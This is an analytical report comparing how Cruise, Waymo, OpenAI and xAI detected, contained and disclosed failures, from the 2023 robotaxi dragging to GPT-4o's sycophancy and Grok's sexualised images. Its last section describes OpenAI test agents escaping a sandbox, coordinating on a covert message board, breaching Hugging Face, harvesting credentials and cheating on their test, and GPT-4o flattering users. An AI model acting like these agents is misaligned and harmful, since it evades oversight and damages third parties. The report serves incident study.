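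It is harder to establish how much of the video Cruise showed the California DMV at their meeting. The DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) states that the video it was shown ended when the car first stopped. Most of the Cruise staff who attended told Quinn Emanuel that they had played the full version, with glitches, but one shared the DMV's recollection. A forensic check of the engineer's computer could not determine which account was correct.

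Even with a perfect connection, viewers might have missed the dragging. Insurance Journal's *GM's Cruise Owns Up to Robotaxi Mess* (2024) reports that two people familiar with the video said it was easy to miss. At the 3:30 meeting, however, city officials noticed the car moving and asked whether the woman was underneath. Two of the four Cruise employees there were also seeing the full video for the first time, and one of them found the movement "very obvious". In either case, Cruise should have told regulators about the dragging, the most important fact, rather than leaving them to spot it in the video.

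The public learned about the dragging through Aaron Peskin, a San Francisco politician, who told a Forbes reporter. Cruise chose not to respond when the reporter asked about it, and Forbes published the story on 6 October.

### Poor judgement or concealment

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. It found the evidence did not establish that staff had set out to mislead anyone in government. Its best argument is that Cruise gave NHTSA the full video within hours and played it repeatedly to city officials. A company planning to hide the dragging from the DMV would have been unwise to show it to other agencies, and the DMV did learn of it from another agency.

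The regulators' findings conflict with this less than they might seem to. The DMV suspended Cruise's permit to carry the public partly because it considered the cars unsafe and partly because Cruise had "misrepresented" safety information. In a companion order on driverless testing, it found that the omission put the public at risk. The DMV did not find in either order that Cruise intended to deceive. The CPUC, which also licensed the taxi service, accused Cruise of misleading it "through omission", according to Lincoln Daily News' *California regulator to hold hearing on GM self-driving unit Cruise*. A CPUC analyst swore that Cruise had not offered her the video on 3 October, while the Cruise employee who phoned her said that he had. Nobody disputes that he failed to mention the dragging.

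Cruise's conduct after the meetings is harder to explain as a mistake. Dan Luu's detailed notes on the Quinn Emanuel report include a message that the deputy general counsel sent minutes after the DMV meeting, in which she wrote that her bigger concern was that "no regulator has really clued in that we moved after rolling over the pedestrian". Other employees recalled hearing that a colleague who had been in the meeting felt lucky that the DMV hadn't asked. Nobody called the DMV back to explain, and the DMV waited another ten days for the full video.

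Quinn Emanuel argued that relief after the meetings does not prove an earlier intent to deceive. That is a fair point about the plan for the meetings, but it does not excuse what followed, because by lunchtime on 3 October at least one senior lawyer knew that the regulators had missed the central fact. The evidence fits a badly planned disclosure that some staff then chose not to correct.

The firm's conclusion also warrants caution because Quinn Emanuel was working for Cruise and GM and did not interview the regulators. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, points out that the firm's report described Cruise's internal discussions at length but not GM's. The CPUC later rejected calls for an independent investigation, according to SFist's *Cruise Fined $112,500 by CPUC Over Pedestrian-Dragging Incident But Avoids Independent Investigation* (2024).

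The US Justice Department went further than the California regulators. In November 2024, as part of an agreement to defer prosecution, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. That is hard to explain as poor judgement alone, although the agreement meant that no court tested the evidence.

Luu thinks the conduct Quinn Emanuel condemned is normal in the technology industry, and probably more open than that of most large companies. If so, an AI developer with no regulator to brief might well disclose less than Cruise did.

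### How the fleet stopped

At 12:40 p.m. on 3 October, Cruise's safety and engineering teams asked senior leaders whether to ground the fleet until a quick fix was ready. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer decided that the data did not justify doing so, given the cars' overall record. Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case", meaning an extremely rare event. The FAA had taken a similar risk when it let the 737 MAX keep flying after the first crash.

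On the morning of 24 October, the California DMV suspended both of Cruise's driverless permits with immediate effect. Cruise could ask for a hearing, but the suspension would stay in force in the meantime, and police could impound any car that violated it. KQED's *California DMV Pumps the Brakes on Cruise Driverless Taxis in San Francisco* reported that Cruise said it would stop driverless operations in the city.

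The DMV had no power over Cruise's cars in Arizona and Texas, but Cruise stopped those itself. On 27 October it told NHTSA that it had paused driverless operations everywhere to rebuild public trust. On 2 November it filed a recall covering the driving systems in 950 vehicles. Such a recall is a formal notice of a safety defect and its remedy, and does not require owners to return anything to a dealer. The remedy was new software that would have kept the car still after the October crash. Cruise promised to install it before any driverless car returned to the road.

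Containment was simple once someone decided on it, because Cruise operated every car in the fleet and could withdraw them all without waiting for customers to act. If Cruise had refused, California could at least have enforced the suspension on its own roads.

But a regulator needs full information to use its power over permits well. The DMV suspended Cruise's permits 11 days after it received the full video. If it had taken as long after a complete briefing on 3 October, it would have suspended them on 14 October, ten days earlier than it did. The permit system may also have given Cruise a reason to keep quiet. The DMV's director was already due at Cruise's offices on 3 October to discuss expanding the San Francisco fleet, so Cruise wanted the goodwill of the official who most needed to hear about the dragging.

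### Penalties and the end of the business

Stopping the cars took less than a month, but the penalties took more than a year.

| Date | Event | Days after crash |
|---|---|---|
| 16 October 2023 | NHTSA opens an investigation into Cruise cars' behaviour around pedestrians | 14 |
| 24 October 2023 | The DMV suspends the driverless permits | 22 |
| 27 October 2023 | Cruise tells NHTSA of a nationwide driverless pause | 25 |
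| 2 November 2023 | Cruise files the recall | 31 |
| 14 December 2023 | Cruise announces that it will cut 24% of its workforce | 73 |
| 20 June 2024 | The CPUC approves a $112,500 penalty | 262 |
| 30 September 2024 | NHTSA announces a $1.5 million penalty over incomplete crash reports | 364 |
| 14 November 2024 | The Justice Department announces a $500,000 criminal fine | 409 |
| 10 December 2024 | GM says it will stop funding Cruise's robotaxi work | 435 |

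Claims Journal (2024) reported that the CPUC imposed the maximum penalty, $7,500 for each of the 15 days Cruise withheld information. Cruise had first offered to pay $75,000. The three government penalties totaled about $2.1 million, while SFist reports that Cruise paid the injured woman an $8 million settlement.

Losing its permits and its owner's confidence hurt Cruise far more. GM replaced nearly all of Cruise's management, according to Fortune (2024). Cruise had designed a software fix within a month, and it put cars back on public roads in 2024 with people behind the wheel, but its driverless taxi service never resumed, so the timeline has no recovery date for it. When GM gave up on the business, it cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand, so the crash was probably not the only cause.

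### Waymo's school bus recall of 2025

Two years later, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had a problem that unfolded more slowly. In September 2025 one of its cars was filmed driving around a stopped school bus in Atlanta, and the video became public. NHTSA opened an investigation in October. By late November the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses since the start of the school year. Waymo updated its cars' software and then, in December, filed a recall covering just over 3,000 vehicles.

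As with Cruise, outsiders drew public attention to the failure, and a federal investigation came before the recall. Unlike Cruise, Waymo kept its cars on the road and relied on the update to contain the problem. Nobody had been injured, which made a full stop harder to justify. Waymo could update its whole fleet as easily as Cruise could, but the Austin district reported further violations after the update, and the US National Transportation Safety Board opened its own investigation in January 2026.

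## GPT-4o in April 2025 and Grok's image tool in January 2026

The public heard about Cruise's crash within hours but learned the most important fact four days later, from a news story. When a chatbot fails, its users often see the failure. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a faulty update to ChatGPT within days of users complaining. Around the turn of 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to produce sexualised images of real women and children. That failure was at least as visible, but xAI restricted the tool only in steps, while governments pressed it to go further.

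### An update that flattered its users

A language model is sycophantic if it pleases the user instead of answering honestly. OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The company did not announce the update prominently because it expected users to notice little change. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

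Users complained over the weekend. One pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger. It replied with lines such as "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew", according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, which takes the example from Bloomberg.

On Sunday 27 April OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged on X that recent updates had made GPT-4o too sycophantic, and promised fixes. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model before a conversation starts. This reduced the flattery but did not remove its cause. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

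OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April, according to a copy on the company's user forum (*Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 2025). OpenAI said it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback, but added little about how this had happened. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) called the post "relatively thin" and found its existence more notable than its content. OpenAI published a much fuller explanation on 2 May, and Willison compared it to a good post-mortem of a service outage.

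OpenAI published its detailed review eight days after it began releasing the GPT-4o update. Restoring the old model served as both containment and recovery, because it stopped the harm and returned the service to normal. Cruise could not do the same, since its earlier software presumably had the same fault.

### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI adjusts its models partly through reinforcement learning, in which reward signals score the model's answers and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a better one. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed the new signal, combined with other changes, had weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately.

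Before the release, OpenAI put the combined update through several checks:

- Offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality. The results generally looked good.
- Safety evaluations, which mostly covered harm by malicious users, along with high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. A failure here would have blocked the release.
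- An A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version and OpenAI compared their reactions with those of other users. They seemed to like it.
- Hands-on testing by experienced staff. Some of them said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

None of the checks that could block a release measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The A/B test was also a poor safeguard against sycophancy because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had trained the model to earn better ratings. A model that had learned to flatter users could be expected to do well on the test.

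The remaining evidence came from human testers, who had not identified sycophancy as such. Some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good metrics because a few testers disliked talking to it. It released the update and later called this "the wrong call".

The testers' unease was what NIST calls a precursor, and precursors are easy to overrate in hindsight. OpenAI did not say how often its testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out to be harmless, and the inquiries that Perrow criticised left out false alarms in the same way. But waiting another week to release a personality change would have done OpenAI very little harm, so even a fairly unreliable warning probably justified a delay.

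OpenAI promised to let behaviour problems block future releases, even when the evidence was a tester's judgement and the A/B results were good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, consider letting volunteers try some updates early, and announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations.

### How one company could reverse it for everyone

About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, and OpenAI ran the model for all of them on its own servers. It could therefore roll back GPT-4o without users installing anything and without approval from any customer or regulator. Such a rollback would have been impossible with an open-weight model.

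OpenAI could also return to the previous version, which had already worked for the same users. It needed to know only that the old version had behaved better than the new one, so it could act before it understood the cause. Three days after the rollback ended, it was still calling its account of the cause provisional. By contrast, the US aviation regulator waited for evidence linking two crashes before it grounded the 737 MAX in 2019.

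A rollback restores the earlier version along with any faults it had. *GPT 4o sycophancy post mortem*, a critique of OpenAI's two explanations, cites Rolling Stone reports about people whose delusions ChatGPT had reinforced. It argues that this had been happening for some time and that the April update made it much worse. OpenAI described the restored version only as "more balanced". The rollback also could not take back advice that people had already received, and OpenAI did not estimate in either explanation how many had acted on it.

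### Grok's image editor

Grok is available through its own app and website and inside X, Musk's social network, where users can use it by tagging it in a post. xAI opened image generation and editing to all users in December 2025, according to AP's *Virginia files 'spicy mode’ lawsuit against Elon Musk’s businesses*. AFP reported in Antena 3's *UE interzice aplicațiile care „dezbracă” oameni* that complaints began after an "edit image" button appeared just before Christmas. The button worked on any picture on the platform, and some people used it to remove clothes from photographs of others without their consent.

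Outsiders could measure the problem almost at once because Grok posted its results in public. The research group AI Forensics examined 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from 25 December to 1 January. More than half of the images it studied showed people in "minimal attire", and 81% of those people appeared to be women, according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* (2026). About 2% appeared to be 18 or younger, though Google's Gemini model estimated their ages from the images.

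The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok posted roughly 3 million sexualised images on X between 29 December and 8 January, including about 23,000 of children. Fox 5 DC's *Virginia sues SpaceX, X and xAI over explicit, child exploitation deepfakes* (2026) reports these figures from a lawsuit that Virginia filed in November 2026. Three million images over 11 days is about 190 a minute. Even if the estimate is several times too high, no team of moderators could have reviewed each image before it appeared.

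When xAI recognised a serious incident is much less clear. Virginia's complaint includes a screenshot of Musk asking Grok on 1 January to put him in a bikini. He evidently knew what the tool could do to a photograph, although the post does not prove that he knew people were using it on children. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reports that at the start of January X's safety account warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. By then the company had publicly acknowledged the misuse, but it was treating it as an offence by users rather than a fault in its product.

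There may have been warning signs months earlier. Virginia says that xAI sent more than 135,000 reports of suspected child exploitation to the US clearing house for such reports between September and December 2025. Some of these may not have involved images made by Grok. If Virginia's allegations are right, xAI was notifying the right body promptly, but more than 90% of its reports were at first useless to the police because they left out basic data about the user and location.

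### Restrictions in steps

X apparently began by removing the media tab from Grok's account, according to Gamereactor's *Ofcom escalates Grok probe*. This made the images harder to browse but no harder to create. X took stronger measures as governments and regulators began to act, including Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator.

| Date in 2026 | Who acted | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 5 January | Ofcom | Contacts X and sets a deadline of 9 January for an explanation |
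| Week of 5 January | European Commission | Orders X to keep its documents about Grok until the end of the year |
| 9 January | X | Limits Grok's image tools on the platform to paying subscribers |
| 10 January | Indonesia | Blocks Grok temporarily |
| 11 January | Malaysia | Blocks Grok temporarily |
| 12 January | Ofcom | Opens a formal investigation into X |
| 14 January | California's attorney general | Opens an investigation into xAI |
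| 14 January, late | xAI | Announces limits on image editing for all Grok users |
| 16 January | California's attorney general | Orders xAI to stop creating and distributing the images |
| 26 January | European Commission | Opens a formal investigation into X |

AP describes limiting Grok's image tool to paying subscribers as a response to the bans in Malaysia and Indonesia, but the limit came a day before the first ban. It came on the day of Ofcom's deadline, which X met, as *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (Mann, 2026) confirms. The timing makes pressure from Ofcom a more plausible trigger than the bans, though the general outcry could have been enough.

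The new limit was weak containment because subscribers could still make the images, and the separate app and website stayed free. Virginia alleges that the limit raised X's revenue from purchases in its mobile app by 18% in a single day.

xAI introduced the broader restriction late on Wednesday 14 January, according to Reuters' *California AG sends cease and desist letter to xAI on deepfake images*. Common Sense Media's *Statement on Investigation Into xAI Over Explicit AI-Generated Images* (2026) dates the opening of California's investigation to the same day. Part of the restriction depended on location, with xAI blocking images of people in bikinis where generating them was illegal, CalMatters (2026) reports. This suggests that xAI was looking for the narrowest restriction that would satisfy the law in each place. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said he appreciated these steps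 but still ordered xAI to stop. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026) cites both criminal and civil law.

Virginia's evidence suggests that the January restrictions did not fully work either. In February, Bonta told Reuters he was still seeking confirmation that the conduct had stopped. Fox 5 DC reports that shortly before Virginia sued on 23 November, state investigators used a test account to get Grok to sexualise ordinary photographs of real people, and Grok did not ask about consent. When Grok refused a request, its reply identified the words that had triggered its filters.

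The company, since renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence, says that it acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool. X said in a post, quoted in Engadget's *Two states sue SpaceX over sexually explicit Grok deepfakes*, that it would keep adjusting its protections as abusers changed tactics. That defence fits determined attackers, some of whom will get round any image generator's filters, better than it fits an investigator who uploads an ordinary photograph and gets what he asks for. If Virginia's account is right, the failure was still not fully contained eleven months after it began.

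Stopping new images would not have removed the old ones. Nearly 30% of the images of children that the Center for Countering Digital Hate had flagged were still publicly available on X a week or more later, according to Virginia's complaint. X could have deleted the copies on its own platform, but it had no control over copies that people had saved or posted elsewhere. The harm to the person in the photograph could therefore continue however thoroughly xAI restricted the tool.

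### What the regulators had achieved by December 2026

None of the investigations in the UK, the EU and California had produced a published finding or penalty over the Grok images by the start of December 2026.

Ofcom moved quickly at first. According to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes*, it opened its investigation a week after contacting X, and on 15 January it called the new restrictions a "welcome development" but continued to investigate. Digital Policy Alert (2026) records that on 3 February Ofcom concluded that xAI itself was outside its jurisdiction in the case. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that the UK's Online Safety Act covers only some chatbots, depending for example on whether users can interact with one another through the service. Ofcom could therefore examine what Grok did on X but had much less power over the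 separate Grok app. In February and March its researchers planned to test X and Grok from their own accounts.

In October Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content. It had found that some unverified accounts could access pornography that X's age checks should have blocked, and X had fixed this immediately. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) states that this flaw was not directly related to the reports about Grok, so the fix does not count as action on the Grok images. The case was still open on 2 December, 324 days after it began.

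The European Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which obliges very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. The Commission is examining, among other things, whether X sent it a risk assessment before adding Grok's functions, according to *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026). In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026), the legal scholar Suzanne Vergnolle found that X had not assessed Grok in any of its three published annual risk reports. X had also classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". The investigation still had no outcome when Vergnolle's article was published on 3 December.

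The Commission fined X €120 million under the same law for other breaches in early December 2025, before the "edit image" button appeared, and accepted the company's remedies for them in July 2026, as Satellifacts' *DSA : Bruxelles accepte les mesures correctives du réseau social X* (2026) reports. The fine was still X's only one under the Act a year later, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*.

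In the United States, Virginia and Oregon have sued under their consumer-protection laws. Virginia is seeking a court order and penalties of up to $2,500 for each wilful violation. The city of Baltimore has also sued. Engadget's report on the two states' lawsuits mentions only an investigation in California, not a lawsuit.

The EU adopted a new law before it had finished applying the existing one. Its member states and parliament revised the AI Act to ban AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, and the ban took effect on 2 December 2026. Companies can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Vergnolle doubts that more rules are the best answer when regulators have not yet enforced the existing ones.

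The California DMV could stop Cruise's driverless cars by suspending a permit, but X operates without a permit that Ofcom could suspend. Ofcom has to gather evidence, issue a provisional decision and hear the company's reply before imposing a fine, and only a court can order internet providers to block X. Indonesia and Malaysia cut off access within days because they did not wait for an investigation to finish, and both restored it by early February after the company promised safeguards. The type of power a regulator has seems to predict how fast it acts better than the seriousness of the harm does.

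### Whether visibility speeds up the response

OpenAI recognised its failure three days after the release began. Public complaints about GPT-4o's flattery probably helped a good deal, because the company's own measures had looked good before the launch and might well have stayed that way. Without them, OpenAI could have taken much longer to notice the problem.

The effect on xAI is harder to see. X publicly acknowledged the misuse less than two weeks after the button appeared, but it could hardly have denied the images when they were on its own platform. It took about three weeks to restrict editing for all users. OpenAI made its first correction within hours of recognising the problem and completed the rollback two days later.

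Both companies ran their models on their own servers, so they could contain failures in similar ways. xAI could have switched off image editing for everyone at the first complaints. That would not have ended all misuse of Grok, but it would have removed the easiest method, and the new button had been there for only a few days. A shortage of staff may explain some of the delay. According to internal documents that Vergnolle cites, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. But turning off a feature does not take a large safety team, and on 9 January X turned off image editing for everyone who was not paying.

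The more likely explanation is that OpenAI wanted to remove the behaviour and xAI wanted to keep much of it. OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, so the rollback removed an update that had failed by OpenAI's own standards. xAI had advertised Grok as willing to answer "spicy questions" that other systems refused, and had given its image tool a "spicy mode". Virginia alleges that Musk personally pressed staff to loosen the restrictions because xAI was trailing its rivals. xAI disputes that it was careless, and no court has tested Virginia's claim, but the sequence of partial limits is what one would expect from a developer trying to keep a selling point.

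Visibility affected disclosure most clearly, because neither company could keep its failure secret. Failures that only the developer can see may stay hidden for weeks or months. Still, the public learned the causes of these two failures at very different speeds. OpenAI published a detailed account within eight days, while much of what outsiders know about decisions inside xAI comes from leaked documents and lawsuits.

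Two cases are too few to show how large these effects are, and both became well known partly because so many people saw the failures. But Waymo's school-bus violations fit the same pattern, since the recall came months after a video of one violation became public.

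## OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face breach of July 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing left their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. Unlike GPT-4o's flattery and Grok's images, which users could see for themselves, this failure began where only OpenAI's staff could have noticed it. Hugging Face found the intrusion, cleared it out and announced it without knowing who was behind it. Four days after the announcement, OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible, although its staff had seen signs of similar behaviour at least three times since May.

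Most of what outsiders know about OpenAI's side comes from OpenAI. Its technical report, published on 26 August, gives the times of the main events to the minute (all times here are UTC). The same day, three outside researchers published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra belong to METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Greenblatt to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. The agreed scope covered the agents' conduct up to 13 July and left out OpenAI's own investigation, so readers can't use the review to confirm what OpenAI's staff knew and when.

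### Warnings before the breach

The test at the centre of the breach was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI switches off some safeguards during the test to find out what a model can do without them. OpenAI intended the agents to have no internet access and no contact with one another, but they shared an internal Artifactory server from which they could install software packages.

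Agents had been using this server in unintended ways since the spring. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent left a note on it asking whether any other agent had a file it needed. Other agents found the note and added their own, and the server became an unofficial message board. On 26 May, agents also used the server to reach the internet.

Around the same date, an internal team at OpenAI noticed an agent using the message board and saw instances of forbidden internet access. OpenAI does not identify the team in its report or say what the team did next. This is the first signal that OpenAI acknowledges its staff saw, and it came more than six weeks before the breach.

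A month later, on 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator rights over the server. The next day, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on the internal network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the server to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. The activity continued for another week, until it overloaded the server and took it offline late on 4 July.

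OpenAI responded much more strongly to the outage. On 5 July staff investigated a new alert, found that someone had taken administrator-level control of the server, and opened a security incident. They took the server offline, kept a copy of its contents and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt server was running by 01:16 on 6 July, less than five and a half hours after OpenAI says it opened the incident. OpenAI also blocked the routes it knew the agents had used and reported the underlying flaw to JFrog, which makes Artifactory.

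OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet at 00:06 on 8 July, and by that afternoon they had a new message board.

| Date | What OpenAI's staff saw | What they did | What they left in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | OpenAI does not say | The board and the route to the internet |
| 27 June | Suspicious network activity, which they traced to ExploitGym | Investigated and let the run continue | The agents' control of the server |
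| 5 July | An outage and a compromised server | Rebuilt the server, revoked credentials and blocked known routes | Other flaws in the same software, and the agents' readiness to look for them |

### Why each response fixed only part of the problem

Responders traced the alert of 27 June to a cybersecurity test, in which agents are supposed to attack targets, so they had an innocent explanation for it. OpenAI has not published the on-call staff's reasoning, but knowing the source may well have made the activity seem less urgent. Responders identified the source before containing the activity, and perhaps instead of containing it.

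On 5 July, responders dealt with what looked like an ordinary break-in. They quickly identified the compromised machine, closed the hole and changed the keys. That might have been enough for a while against an outside attacker, but the intruders were OpenAI's own agents. Restarting the tests two days later gave them another chance to attack a server that still had flaws nobody at OpenAI knew about. The US aviation regulator took a similar risk when it let the 737 MAX keep flying after the first crash.

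Rebuilding the server could not change what the agents had learned. OpenAI was testing several models, but an experimental one used only for internal research carried out most of the breach. This model had trained while the message board and the route to the internet were both open. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind it and found that the model had probed beyond its permitted bounds more and more often as training went on. Some of this probing earned rewards, which made the model more likely to probe again.

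The test itself gave agents another reason to look for a way out. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the breach, and some of those may be impossible. These 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up on a task, and that the longer they worked on a hard one, the more likely they were to join the board. All of this was still true when the tests restarted on 7 July.

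The team in late May and the responders in June had seen the message board, but according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the response of 5 July were not aware of the board or its significance. The rebuild wiped the board only as a side effect. Information had got lost inside Cruise in much the same way.

By 27 June, responders had already seen agents break the limits on their test. OpenAI therefore had stronger evidence of a problem than it did before the GPT-4o update, when its testers were uneasy.

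### Two investigations of one intrusion

OpenAI says its agents compromised Hugging Face's internal systems between Saturday 11 July and Monday 13 July. The agents gained administrator-level access to several groups of servers less than 13 hours after their first foothold. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 8 and 13 July, and that roughly 700 of them joined the attack.

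An automated system at Hugging Face, which uses a language model to sort real threats from routine alerts, flagged the intrusion. The company closed the holes the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced stolen credentials and reported the intrusion to law enforcement agencies. On Thursday 16 July, it announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which suggests it took about three days to disclose the intrusion publicly after recognising it. Hugging Face also promised that serious alerts would in future reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, so the weekend may have delayed its response.

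Hugging Face could tell that an AI agent system had carried out the attack, but it contained the intrusion, notified the authorities and went public before it knew which model was involved. NIST recommended this order in 2012, and it suited Hugging Face well because the company could protect its own systems without learning whose agents had been inside them. *SEC536*, a course description from the security training organisation SANS, reports that Hugging Face rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure.

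Hugging Face's investigators first tried to analyse the attack records with commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. Older response plans would not have covered this problem. The investigators switched to an open-weight model on Hugging Face's own machines and finished in hours what they said would usually take days.

It is less certain that Hugging Face's response ended the attack. OpenAI credited the company with detecting and stopping the activity, but many agents' runs had already ended early on 12 July, for reasons that Wijk and colleagues could not establish, and traffic on the message board had peaked the day before. As with Cruise's taxi, luck may have helped limit the damage.

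After reading Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Neither company yet knew that the intruders were still active inside OpenAI's research network.

OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about the agents at 12:03 on Sunday 19 July. Responders began stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five and a half hours later. In that time, agents gained administrator control of a research cluster and read 956 entries in a store of keys and passwords. OpenAI had still not linked any of this to Hugging Face.

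OpenAI and Hugging Face linked the agents to the breach on 20 July, when they shared evidence each had found separately. Responders going through files the agents had left on an outside service found credentials for Hugging Face and asked the company to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own response, and that its investigation had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and the outside account where the agents had stored their files.

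OpenAI announced its involvement the next day. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the breach "a significant security incident during evaluation of our models" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*).

OpenAI widened its containment measures after learning that its agents had breached Hugging Face. On 19 July it had been stopping one set of tests. It then blocked ExploitGym from running at all and cut most of its research environment's outside connections. By 23 July it had reportedly shut down all work involving the experimental model's family and locked away the weights. On 25 July it stopped all remaining training and use of the main model and of others derived from it. It had still missed a checkpoint, a copy saved during training, which it found and shut down on 29 July. As far as OpenAI's report shows, nobody outside the company ordered any of these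 steps.

Hugging Face could protect itself before it knew who the attacker was, but it could not switch off the agents, which kept working inside OpenAI's network for six days after leaving Hugging Face's.

### How long each step took

| Interval | Dates in 2026 | Length |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's staff first see unauthorised activity, to first shutdown of ExploitGym runs | Around 26 May to 19 July | About 54 days |
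| June alert, to breach of Hugging Face | 27 June to 11 July | 14 days |
| Tests restart, to agents reaching the internet again | 7 July to 8 July, 00:06 | A day at most |
| Agents reach the internet again, to breach of Hugging Face | 8 July to 11 July, 04:38 | Just over 3 days |
| Breach, to Hugging Face's public disclosure | 11 to 16 July | 5 days |
| Breach, to OpenAI's alert | 11 to 19 July | 8 days |
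| OpenAI's alert, to first shutdown of ExploitGym runs | 19 July, 12:03 to 17:37 | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| OpenAI's alert, to attribution and notification of Hugging Face | 19 to 20 July | Under 36 hours |
| Attribution, to OpenAI's public disclosure | 20 to 21 July | 1 day |
| First shutdown of ExploitGym runs, to last shutdown of a related model | 19 to 29 July | 10 days |
| OpenAI's public disclosure, to its full report | 21 July to 26 August | 36 days |

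OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July, one day after attribution, two days after the July alert, ten days after the breach and eight weeks after the first sighting in May. Most of the delay came before the July alert, while OpenAI had evidence that it had not understood or had not thought serious.

The start date of the attack is also debatable. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of the attacker's actions, according to its technical timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). The first was at 02:28 on 9 July, two days before OpenAI's date for the breach. Hugging Face included the agents' route through other organisations' systems in the attack, while OpenAI counted from the first compromise of Hugging Face's own machines. The later date matters more to Hugging Face's customers, but the harm to an owner of one of the intermediate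 systems had begun by 9 July.

OpenAI notified Hugging Face a day before going public, but the owners of affected accounts on other services heard later. On 28 July, OpenAI was still finding accounts that its agents had got into, and said it would continue to notify the owners directly. Some owners could therefore have read about the incident a week or more before learning that it involved them.

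### What OpenAI corrected and what it added

Some of the differences between accounts are small. The introduction to OpenAI's report dates the first containment measures to 20 July, but the report's list of events shows responders stopping runs on the afternoon of 19 July. The later date presumably refers to measures taken after the link with Hugging Face became clear. The report dates OpenAI's first contact with Hugging Face to 17 July, while Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, gives 16 July, based on a talk that OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference in early August.

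Other changes affected how the public understood the failure. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) blamed GPT-5.6 Sol, a model already on sale, and "an even more capable pre-release model". Readers could reasonably have inferred that the second model would soon go on sale too. A week later OpenAI said the model was a research prototype it had never intended to release.

The first announcement also said that OpenAI's security team had discovered the activity internally. That was true of the activity on OpenAI's own network. But the team discovered it six days after the agents had left Hugging Face and three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the breach, so the statement gave OpenAI too much credit.

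OpenAI first described the agents as intent on stealing the solutions to their test, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Many of the agents had already obtained the right answers by cheating and feared that the scorer would check how they had got them. OpenAI confirmed in August that the scorer made no such check.

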